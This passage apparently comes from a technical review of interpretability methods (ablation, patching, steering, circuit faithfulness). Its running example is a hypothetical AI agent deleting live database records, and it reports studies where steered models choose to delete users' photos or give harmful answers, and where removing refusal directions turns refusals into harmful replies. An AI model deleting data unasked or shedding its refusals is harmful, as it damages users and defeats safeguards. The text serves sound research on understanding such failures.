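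Ahmad and colleagues also used the model's weights alone to calculate how closely the core's output matches what each later direction reads. The closer the match, the larger γ tended to be (rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.82), as expected if the coupling is part of the trained model. The rescaling step that Rushing and Nanda identified explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons Ahmad's team checked. However, these tests swapped the core's signal instead of deleting it, and rescaling should matter most when the signal is deleted.

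Finally, they returned to GPT-2 small and treated two of the name movers as the core. Ten of the heads in the published circuit sit in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that earlier researchers had labeled backup name movers. The strongest counterweight by far was the head that McDougall and colleagues had described as suppressing the current prediction. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The last had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the team controlled the suppressing head along with the core.

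### Do backups switch on?

A dormant backup should do nothing as the main mechanism weakens until the signal drops below some level, and then become more active. A counterweight should respond from the start, in proportion to the loss. The measurements by Ahmad and colleagues look like the second pattern, so I think their counterweight account is the better one for the cases they studied.

These results, however, come from only one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and ten heads in GPT-2 small. The team chose directions with recognizable vocabulary, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. A slightly curved line predicted the effects of intermediate doses better than a straight one, so the data show a smooth response but not an exactly linear one. The response levels off beyond a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out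 a part that is inactive in the intact model and switches on only after a removal.

The results of Gong and colleagues don't settle the question, because they also compare only two states. A head that reduces its opposition and an inactive head that becomes active would both become more important after the name movers are removed.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, come closer to separating the two by dividing the compensation into parts. They removed ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that suppress the current prediction supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. These heads subtracted only 0.41 in the intact model, so they could not have supplied all 0.97. The remaining heads and MLP layers supplied another 0.51, and the rest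 came from rescaling. But the 0.51 is a net figure, and it could include reduced suppression by components that nobody has identified.

The same study found that compensation shrinks as models grow. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated fully, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. A removal that appears harmless in a small model may therefore do damage in a larger one. The trend also appeared in a second model family, but both families were tested on the same name-retrieval task, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

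On both accounts, a small drop in the behavior during a necessity test doesn't show that the mechanism played a small part. To learn how much the mechanism contributed in the original run, the investigator can remove it while holding later parts of the model at their original values, so that they can't compensate. To learn whether removing the mechanism would prevent future harm, the investigator has to let the later parts respond, as they would in the deployed model.

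### Removing two pathways together

Apart from compensation, a single removal can mislead because a model may have two active routes to the same harm. For example, the agent might delete records in 40% of its runs. Removing either mechanism A or mechanism B alone might lower the rate to 25%, while removing both might lower it to 2%.

Judging by the single removals, each mechanism accounts for 15 percentage points, which makes 30 in total. Yet removing both eliminates 38. The other 8 points come from runs in which either mechanism would have been enough. If removing a mechanism never causes a deletion, the simplest way to divide 40 harmful runs out of 100 is this:

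| What the deletion depends on | Runs | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 15 | stops | continues | stops |
| B only | 15 | continues | stops | stops |
| Either A or B | 8 | continues | continues | stops |
| Neither | 2 | continues | continues | continues |

Removing only A or only B does not change the outcome of the 8 runs in the third row. If some runs need A and B together, more than 8 runs must belong in this row. Mechanism A was enough to produce a deletion in 23 runs, but removing it from the intact model prevents only 15. If the investigator removes B first, removing A then prevents all 23, lowering the deletion rate from 25% to 2%. The same holds for B when A is removed first.

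The probability of necessity for A alone is 15 out of 40, or about 0.38, which makes A look like a minor contributor. For the pair, it is 38 out of 40, or 0.95. A company that tested only A would miss that the two mechanisms together explain nearly all of the deletions.

Joint removal isn't enough by itself either. The rate would also fall from 40% to 2% if A caused the whole drop and B contributed nothing, so the investigator needs all four conditions: intact, without A, without B and without both. The overlap is also harder to measure than the overall drop. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error on the 8-point overlap is about 16 points, and reducing it to 8 points takes about 400 runs per condition.

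When Gong and colleagues removed both the name movers and their backups from GPT-2 small, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group separately. In the invented example, the ratio is about 1.3.

Testing every combination of candidate mechanisms soon becomes impractical as their number grows, since ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations. Gong and colleagues' method avoids this by removing the known mechanisms as a group and then testing each remaining candidate once. The number of tests then grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the researcher must already know which mechanisms to remove first.

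### When no change is uninformative

Removing a mechanism sometimes has no effect because there was nothing to change. Tagliabue and colleagues, for example, studied pain in 25 openly available models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, other negative emotions and neutral topics.

Adding the pain direction made all 25 models express distress, often about being worthless or a failure. The 50 prompts used were neutral, about things like putting an object in a drawer, and each ended in "I feel:". In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and offered it two buttons, one that deleted the user's photos and one that did nothing. The model chose deletion in 75% of trials with the pain direction added, 13% with a random direction of the same size, and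 none with no added direction.

Tagliabue and colleagues then removed the direction and gave the models 100 conversations in which the user insulted them, dismissed them or repeatedly rejected their work. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before.

Even if the direction is sufficient for distress, the experiment can't show that it is unnecessary, because the intact models weren't expressing distress in the first place. They mostly agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no human feelings. As the researchers point out, the result shows only that removing the direction leaves these particular replies unchanged. The button test would have had the same problem, because the unsteered model never chose to delete the photos, so removing the direction couldn't have made deletion less frequent.

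The one exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest instruction-tuned model in the study. It normally responded to hostile messages seriously. After the researchers removed two versions of the pain direction, it treated the hostility as a joke in 26 of 100 conversations. It never did this with nothing removed, or after they removed a fear direction, a negative-emotion direction or a random one. So removing the pain direction could affect behavior, but here it changed the tone of the replies and did not relieve any distress.

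A removal can also fail without anyone noticing. Tagliabue and colleagues checked theirs by measuring how much of the direction remained while the models generated text. Editing the weights reduced it to zero at every layer, but some attempts to project it out during generation did not. One reduced it by only about 40%, because the team had removed a slightly different direction at each layer from the one it was measuring. Without that check, a failed removal would have looked like evidence that the direction didn't matter.

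A removal test needs prompts on which the intact model does the harm without being steered. If the baseline rate is zero, steering the model into the behavior and then projecting out the same direction doesn't help, because that only undoes the steering. Suppose the agent deletes records in 40 of 100 intact runs and in 40 of 100 runs after a removal that the investigator has checked. The true change in the rate is then probably no more than about 14 points either way. This is evidence that removing this mechanism alone won't fix the problem, and the next step is to look for a second pathway and remove both.

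## Switching a mechanism on, and putting it back after removal

Removing the deadline neuron can show that the agent's deletions depend on it. To test sufficiency, the researcher switches the neuron on in runs where the agent would otherwise leave the records alone, such as runs on the same prompt without the deadline, and counts the deletions.

### Adding, clamping and copying

The simplest way to switch on a direction is *activation addition*. If r is a direction of length 1 and x is an activation, the researcher replaces x while the model runs with

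x′ = x + k r

The number k sets the strength. If r came from the difference between two averages, a natural choice for k is the distance between them. Adding that amount moves a typical activation from the average without the behavior to the average with it.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever its starting value, while clamping sets the feature to a chosen value. To switch a feature on by clamping, the researcher uses the earlier formula, x′ = x + (c − f) d, with c set to a value the feature takes when the behavior occurs. If the urgency feature is usually 8 on prompts with a deadline, clamping it to 8 changes nothing in a run where it is already 8, whereas addition would push it higher.

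The clamping formula assumes that adding one unit of d raises the feature's value by one, which isn't always true. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose value rose by only about 0.28 per unit, so they had to add about 3.5 times as much as the formula suggests to reach the value they wanted. Researchers can check for this by running the autoencoder again on the altered activation.

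Patching takes the new value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the steps with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt (the destination), but overwrite one activation, such as the output of an MLP layer, with the saved one.
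3. Check whether "Paris" has become more likely compared with "Rome".
4. Repeat for the other layers or components.

If the swap makes "Paris" more likely, the copied activation carries information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the swap doesn't change whatever the model uses to recognize English or to expect a place name.

A copied activation normally affects every later part of the model. In *path patching*, the researcher passes the copied value to only one later part, and all the others receive the original. Suppose changing head A changes the output, and a later head B reads from A. A might act on the output only through B, or it might act directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. If the researcher passes A's copied value only to the output, the output changes only if A acts on it directly.

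### Noising and denoising

Researchers can copy activations between the two runs in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call the prompt that produces the behavior "clean" and the other one "corrupted", so when the behavior is harmful, the clean run is the harmful one. *Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behavior appears. *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behavior stops. For the database agent, denoising copies the neuron's value from the run with the deadline into the run without it, and noising does the reverse.

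Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behavior, and noising as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behavior. They stress that neither result implies the other. In the earlier examples, only noising finds mechanisms A and B when a deletion requires both, and only denoising finds them when either is enough.

They also give an invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", even though the neuron needs the head to recognize the phrase, because the patched-in value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".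 A component that passes a denoising test may therefore be only the last step of the mechanism.

Copying more of a model's internal state also copies more of the results of its earlier computation. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B questions about things with two names, such as the video game Battlefield Play4Free, also known as BFP4F. Over 500 pairs of questions, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole residual stream at one layer and token from the common-name run into the rare-name run raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of a feature that earlier researchers had linked to familiar names lowered it by 0.2 points. The information that improved the answers was therefore in that part of the stream but not in the feature.

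### Three claims that share a name

Researchers use the word "sufficient" for at least three different claims:

- Adding the mechanism to an intact model produces the behavior.
- The mechanism produces the behavior alone, with the rest of the model disabled.
- Restoring the mechanism after removing it brings the behavior back.

Suppose the database agent deletes records only when the urgency feature is active and the agent has opened the live database. Switching urgency on in a run where it was inactive produces a deletion if the agent has opened the live database, but not if it has opened a test copy. With the rest of the model disabled, urgency can't produce a deletion because the agent can't write a command. In a run where the agent deleted records, removing urgency stops the deletion and restoring it brings the deletion back, because everything else the deletion requires is still in place.

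*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses "sufficient" to describe the effect of adding directions to an intact model. Researchers who study circuits usually call a circuit sufficient if it works alone. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as reproducing the behavior while every connection outside the circuit takes its activations from a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests sufficiency by resample-ablating everything outside the circuit, and necessity by keeping only what is outside it. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, recommends denoising to find "which components alone flip the call". But denoising leaves the rest of the model running, so "alone" there means only that the researcher changed nothing else.

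The hardest of these standards for a mechanism to meet is producing the behavior by itself. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for circuits that distinguish animate from inanimate things. The circuits that could reproduce the behavior by themselves were often large and spread out, yet disabling just 20 of the highest-ranked connections left less than a tenth of the behavior by the study's measure.

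Switching a mechanism on directly also skips the computation that would normally activate it. In the explanation of the deleted database, the deadline activated the urgency feature, and the feature caused the deletion. Steering the agent toward urgency tests only the second step. The agent might delete records whenever someone forces the feature on, even if deadlines never activate it. The investigator can test the first step by adding a deadline to the prompt and measuring the feature.

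Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested a direction in a Llama model by both adding and removing it. The direction separated two kinds of response to the study's prompts. Adding it raised one kind from 0% to 86%, while removing it lowered the natural rate from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50. On a second set of prompts, removing a similar direction lowered the rate from 23 in 50 to 5 in 50. This is much better evidence than steering alone, although the responses that remained must have had another cause.

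Che and Li found directions for which the tests give conflicting results. They studied how often models decline to answer because they don't recognize a name, and ran three tests using only values that occur naturally. *Installation* copies the mechanism's value from a prompt with an unknown name into a matched prompt with a known one. *Removal* copies in the opposite direction. *Downstream rescue* alters an earlier part of the model, which changes both the mechanism and the behavior, and then restores only the mechanism.

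The installation and removal figures are fractions of the natural difference in behavior between the two kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer about unknown names 44.75 percentage points more often than about known ones, and installing one direction reproduced 0.89 of that gap. The rescue figure is the fraction of the earlier alteration's effect that restoring the mechanism reverses. The comparison case was a set of 147 features that Pythia 70M, a very small model, uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects.

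| Mechanism | Installation | Removal | Downstream rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Unknown-name direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Verb-agreement features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Installing the direction in Llama can produce most of the behavior, but removing it at the place tested has little effect. In Gemma, removing the direction has a larger effect than installing it. The small effect of removal in Llama may be partly because later layers compensate, or because the same information is available elsewhere, since Che and Li edited only the last token of each name. In a separate test on Gemma, removing a refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

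### The rescue test

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) reports a rescue test on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech. Foo and Lee paired each of 588 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same subject and converted both to audio with a text-to-speech program. The direction r is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, taken at the last token at layer 16 of 28. They tested r on 238 pairs from four categories of harm that they had not used to find r.

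Their measure of refusal depends on the first token of the answer. Refusals tend to start with a word such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with one such as "Sure" or "Here". If R is a fixed list of refusal openings, C is a list of compliant openings, and z is each token's logit, the refusal margin is

G = log Σ_R eᶻ − log Σ_C eᶻ

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the total probabilities of the two lists, so a positive margin means that the model leans toward refusing. The test has three steps:

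1. Run the model unaltered. Record the margin and the amount of r at the prompt's last token, a = x · r.
2. Project r out at every token, rescale each activation to its original size, and record the margin again.
3. Repeat the removal, but this time add a r back at every token, and record the margin once more.

The result is the share of the lost margin that comes back:

recovery = (G_restored − G_removed) / (G_intact − G_removed)

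Removing the direction lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Putting it back recovered an average of 0.950 of the lost margin, which would return a prompt with those average margins to about 6.5. The same procedure with a random coordinate recovered 0.000. Foo and Lee also added r to the harmless requests, at a strength equal to the distance between the two averages, and this raised the margin by 7.24.

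A recovery near 1 is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers put back exactly the amount they had removed at the last token, so the activation there was close to the original. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the removal caused the damage through a side effect such as the rescaling. It also shows that one number from the last token can replace the different amounts removed at other tokens. It doesn't show that r alone can produce a refusal, because the rest of the model was working throughout. Che and Li's version of the test is harder to pass, because the earlier alteration can affect the output through routes that bypass the mechanism.

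A rescue test also needs a removal that works. If backups had kept the margin at 6.8, there would have been almost nothing to recover, and dividing by such a small number would have made the result meaningless.

Foo and Lee measured the recovery only in the margin, and a change in the margin doesn't always change the answer. Removing a direction shifted the margin by similar amounts in four audio models, but it turned 75% of Qwen's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 49% of Voxtral's, 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA's. Part of the original effect may also come from wording, because Foo and Lee generated the harmless requests from templates. When they found the direction again using naturally worded harmless requests, removing it lowered the margin by 1.79 instead of 7.10.

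### When patching and ablation disagree

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) applied both kinds of test to groups of attention heads in Foundation-Sec, a Llama model fine-tuned for computer security. The model classified PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign. Fetterman used 293 pairs, each with a malicious and a benign script that shared a suspicious feature, and kept only pairs that the model classified correctly. Patching the group mainly tested sufficiency, and ablating it mainly tested necessity.

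Patching four heads in layer 12 reduced the average margin in favor of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89, but it changed the verdict for only 87 of the 293 pairs. Half of the pairs involved the DownloadFile command. Their margin fell by about 5 on average, but only 16% of their verdicts changed, presumably because many of these scripts started with a much larger margin.

Including a fifth head, L12H2, reduced the effect of patching but increased the effect of ablation, which lowered the margin by 2.17 instead of 1.89. Fetterman concludes that this head is a helper that contributes to necessity but isn't part of the sufficient core.

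I doubt that the disagreement is between sufficiency and necessity. Fetterman describes patching as copying activations from a malicious script into a benign one, which should make the benign script look more malicious. But the reported effects are reductions in the malicious margin, as one would expect from copying benign activations into a malicious script. If that is what was done, the patching was noising, and both experiments tested removal. Their results could still disagree, because patching gives the head its value from the benign script, while ablation disables the head. If L12H2 favored "malicious" slightly more on the benign script than on the malicious one, copying its value would raise the margin, and disabling the head would lower the margin.

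The choice of test also affects which parts a researcher picks for steering. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, wanted to make models refuse harmless requests. They ran each model on a request such as "Instructions to plant a flower" and patched one attention head, giving it its value from "Instructions to plant a bomb". They scored the head by how much this favored the model's response to the bomb request over its response to the flower request, then steered through the highest-scoring heads. In Qwen-14B, adding the difference in average activations at these heads succeeded 46% of the time, averaged over many settings, compared with 27% for heads chosen by setting each one to zero and 25% for randomly chosen heads. Heads chosen by patching usually worked better than those chosen by zeroing, but when the task was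 to make Qwen-14B write in verse, the heads chosen by zeroing did better with this steering method, at 36% against 28%.

### Removing a direction that steers

Developers can use a probe's direction both to detect a behavior and to steer against it, but successful steering doesn't establish that the model relies on that direction. In April 2026, an independent researcher also tested whether such directions were necessary by projecting them out. The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some directions were differences between averages, and others came from a trained classifier.

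All of the directions could steer the models, but removing them gave mixed results. In Llama 3, removing either the classifier's direction or the difference between averages reduced refusals, but only removing the difference between averages worked for sycophancy. In Gemma 2, removing the classifier's direction reduced refusals, while removing the difference between averages raised them by 3 percentage points. In Mistral 7B, removing the difference between averages did not work, and removing the classifier's direction did not work at three of four checkpoints.

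The proposed explanation is that a difference between averages can include something that accompanies the behavior without causing it, such as formality or sentence length. Projecting out that difference may then remove the accompanying feature and leave most of the cause in place. For Gemma 2, the researcher removed the largest source of variation within each group of prompts and then found a new direction. Projecting out this direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

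These experiments cover only two behaviors in four model families. The researcher also proposed a rule for choosing which direction to remove, but set its threshold using the same 22 cases on which it succeeded. When a removal has no effect, later layers may have restored the signal. Still, the Gemma result is a clear case where successful steering would have given a developer false confidence in a direction.

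### Dose-response curves

A sufficiency test's result can depend on how strongly the researcher switches the mechanism on. A *dose-response curve* shows the rate of the behavior at several strengths. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose when removing a mechanism, and the same approach works when adding one.

Che and Li tested a Gemma feature that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. On 400 questions about such names, the feature's value never exceeded 31.7 without intervention, and the model declined to answer 37.0% of the time. Setting the feature to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, raised the refusal rate to 38.5%, a difference that could be chance. Setting the feature to 117.8, the level reached by the published steering method, raised the rate to 49.0%. The published method also edits the tokens after the name, and on another 400 questions it raised the rate from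 33% to 79%.

A natural-sized dose tests whether the values the model produces by itself can affect the behavior. A very large dose shows that later layers respond to a strong enough push, possibly through computations that natural values never engage. If the urgency feature was 8 when the agent deleted the database, producing deletions by setting it to 80 is weak evidence that the feature caused the original deletion. Natural doses can still have sizable effects. Setting a refusal direction in the same Gemma model to its average value on prompts that call for refusal raised refusals by 29 points.

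Strong steering can also hide an effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B with a direction that made it give harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose with steering strength, then fell as the text broke down. At a strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent and one was harmful. Only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5. Cao and colleagues counted only coherent answers as misaligned, so someone who tested only the highest strength would have found almost no harm and might have dismissed the direction.

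The same setting can also produce different doses at different layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same setting applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a two-billion-parameter model as at layer 22, because the activations at layer 24 were larger, and the text lost coherence. Measuring the dose against the mechanism's natural variation at each layer, as Foo and Lee did with the distance between averages, makes such results easier to compare.

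## When the explanation covers only part of the computation

An investigator who attributes a deletion to the urgency feature has identified one feature in a very large dictionary, which only approximates the model's activations. *Coverage* is the share of the model's relevant computation that an explanation accounts for, and the *unexplained remainder* is the rest, which is large with current methods. A removal test can still give a correct result for the part it removes, but how much that result explains depends on what the remainder contains.

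### Where the remainder comes from

The error that a sparse autoencoder leaves is partly systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) showed that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Later layers may be using the information that the autoencoder misses.

Errors also appear in *attribution graphs*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Its features each read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. For a single prompt, they then drew a graph of how the tokens and active features contribute to one another and to the output. At each layer and token, an *error node* represents the part of the MLP output that the transcoder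 failed to predict. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what produced them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the input to the refusal features.

These graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they show what information the attention heads moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model picked 1945.

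Finally, researchers leave out parts of the computation on purpose to make an explanation readable. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove about nine-tenths of a graph's nodes with a 20% drop in its coverage score. Researchers who describe a circuit of attention heads likewise omit the heads whose effects look small.

### How much current explanations cover

The most common measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU). If y is the true activation, ŷ its reconstruction and ȳ the average activation, then

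FVU = average of |y − ŷ|² / average of |y − ȳ|²

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 27% for a cross-layer transcoder trained on Qwen3-8B. The FVU was highest in the middle layers, at roughly 40%. Ameisen and colleagues, using more features, had reached 11.5% on a small 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives errors of about 16% for its sparse autoencoders. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the FVU by about 11% of its value, so halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features, if the trend continued that far.

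Two other scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Over 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues measured an average completeness score of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617. The replacement score is lower because every step in a chain has to avoid error nodes. If features and tokens supply 90% of the input at each step, only about 59% of the influence through a five-step chain avoids them (0.9⁵).

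A harder test is to run the model on the features alone, with no error nodes to correct it. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer model, the features-only version had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the prompts.

### Reconstructing an activation and removing an effect

None of these figures measures how much of a harmful behavior the features account for. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs 80% of the variance in the database agent's activations at one layer, and the agent deletes records in 40 of 100 runs. An investigator holds all the features at their average values, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, and finds that the agent now deletes records in 18 of 100 runs. The intervention has removed 22 of the 40 deletions, or 55% of the effect. The table shows how the features can account for 80% of the variance but only 55% of the deletions.

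| Part of the activation | Share of variance | Deletions that stop without it |
|---|---|---|
| Features for topic and formatting | 70% | 0 |
| Urgency feature | 10% | 22 |
| Unexplained remainder | 20% | 18 |

The 80% measures how much of the activation's variation the features reproduce, including any variation the agent doesn't use when deciding to delete. The 55% measures how much the deletions depend on those features. A better dictionary that learned more about formatting could raise the 80% to 90% and leave the 55% unchanged.

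In the table, the other 45% of the effect comes from this layer's remainder. In other cases it could bypass the layer, or a backup could produce it after the removal. The investigator can check by holding the error at its average, leaving the features alone, and counting the deletions again.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a case where the two kinds of measure disagree. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for the output. This reconstructed the activations less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct is therefore irrelevant to the model's behavior.

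### What a removal can show

Removing a feature changes the running model, including the parts nobody understands. The error stays in place, and later layers compute from the whole altered activation. If the deletion rate falls from 40% to 5%, the intervention caused the fall, even if nobody can describe the rest of the computation. Similarly, a randomized trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure before anyone knows how it works.

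This argument requires an intervention on the model itself. In an attribution graph, the error nodes are fixed numbers calculated for one prompt. If a researcher changes an early feature, the real remainder in later layers changes too, but the error nodes do not. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the real model and in the version with fixed error nodes. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the real model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) do the same in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study of Haiku.

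*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) shows that removing features can be informative even when the features leave much of the computation unexplained. The study examined verb agreement in Pythia 70M. Removing a few features eliminated this ability, even with all the autoencoder errors (the parts of the activations that the features don't capture) left in place. The errors therefore didn't contain a substitute for those features, but removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *RelP* (2025) replicated both results with a different method of finding circuits.

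The conclusions an investigator can draw from removing a mechanism depend on what the unexplained part of the computation does. In the simplest case, that part is irrelevant to the behavior. If it contains only information about the layout of the agent's messages, removing urgency stops the deletions, and a full account of the unexplained part would add nothing to the explanation.

The remainder may instead interact with the mechanism. Suppose a deletion requires both urgency and the information, carried by the remainder, that the agent has opened the live database. Removing urgency again stops the deletions, but the explanation omits the second condition. If urgency is always active and the agent opens the live database in 30% of the test runs, the deletion rate is 30%. If the company later gives the agent tasks that use the live database 90% of the time, the rate rises to 90% with no change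 in urgency.

The remainder may also contain a second cause. If that cause acts in different runs, removing urgency might lower the deletion rate from 40% to 18%, which shows that something else also causes deletions, even if the investigator can't name it. If it acts in the same runs and is sufficient by itself, removing urgency changes nothing. The investigator can't then remove both causes, as with two known mechanisms, because no feature represents the second one and removing the whole error may break the model. Low coverage is therefore the biggest problem when a removal has little effect, since this may only mean that the dictionary has no feature for the other cause. A large drop is still good evidence about the part removed.

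### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Removing one part doesn't test whether an explanation includes everything important. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the name movers in GPT-2 small, proposed three criteria for a whole circuit. The circuit should reproduce the behavior without the rest of the model (*faithfulness*), leave out nothing that contributes (*completeness*), and contain nothing unnecessary (*minimality*).

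*Sparse Feature Circuits* measures faithfulness by holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. If m(C) is the model's performance with only circuit C working, m(M) is the intact model's performance and m(∅) is its performance with everything averaged, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the intact model favors the correct verb by 5 logits, the circuit alone favors it by 4, and the fully averaged model favors it by 1. Faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. To test completeness, researchers remove the circuit and apply the same formula to what is left. The ideal result is 0, because any remaining performance must come from outside the circuit. (Completeness scores for attribution graphs measure something else, and their ideal value is 1.)

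In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied the criteria to models that learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 1.14 on prompts with rare words as labels. It fell to 0.67 when 79 attention heads worked normally at the last token and the other heads' outputs there were replaced with outputs from similar prompts. It was 0.19 when all the heads' outputs there were replaced, so the formula gives a faithfulness of about 0.5. This tests only the final stage of the computation, because the model processed all the earlier tokens normally.

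The result also depended on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, an earlier version of the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. After they added 110 more heads, the circuit alone produced about twice the intact model's margin. They call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But the larger margin means the circuit omits heads that reduce the margin in the intact model, so it still doesn't accurately account for the size of that model's margin.

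No single head was necessary. Removing one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14, but removing 20 of the heads that retrieve labels lowered it by 0.74.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains why removing parts one at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it isn't. Removing any one part may break a circuit that still works when several parts are removed together. For example, if one head raises a score and another lowers it by the same amount, removing either head changes the answer, but removing both does not.

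A high faithfulness score can mislead too. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size that four automated methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the intact model's answers on new prompts. (On one task they used correct answers instead.) They attribute this partly to the test itself, because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Restoring some of the original inputs reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings that they had selected for this experiment. However, they also measured agreement by running circuits with replaced inputs, so it isn't a fully independent standard.

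For these reasons, *MechRL* (2026) accepts a circuit only if the circuit is faithful, removing it from the full model destroys the behavior, and a random circuit of the same size fails to reproduce the behavior.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Two stricter tests also check whether the parts represent what they are supposed to. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations can be swapped for those from other prompts without changing the behavior. Researchers make all the permitted swaps and check whether the behavior persists. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the aim as scoring a claim about what information is present in every part of a model and how the model combines it.

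Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the agent's decision to delete depends only on urgency, which depends only on whether the prompt mentions a deadline. To test this, the researcher runs a prompt with a deadline, but replaces the urgency value with one from another deadline prompt and everything else at that layer with values from a random prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the deletion rate should stay the same. If it falls from 40% to 10%, the hypothesis is missing something, such as the information that the live database is open. Removing urgency would not have revealed this omission. A hypothesis that counts the whole model as relevant always passes because it allows no swaps, so the score means little unless we also know how much of the model the explanation includes.

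Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a neural network. A researcher matches each variable in the simple model to a part of the network, then performs *interchange interventions*, which set a variable and its matching part to the values they would have on another input. If the simple model is exact, it and the network always give the same output under these interventions. If they agree only sometimes, the rate of agreement measures how faithful the simplification is.

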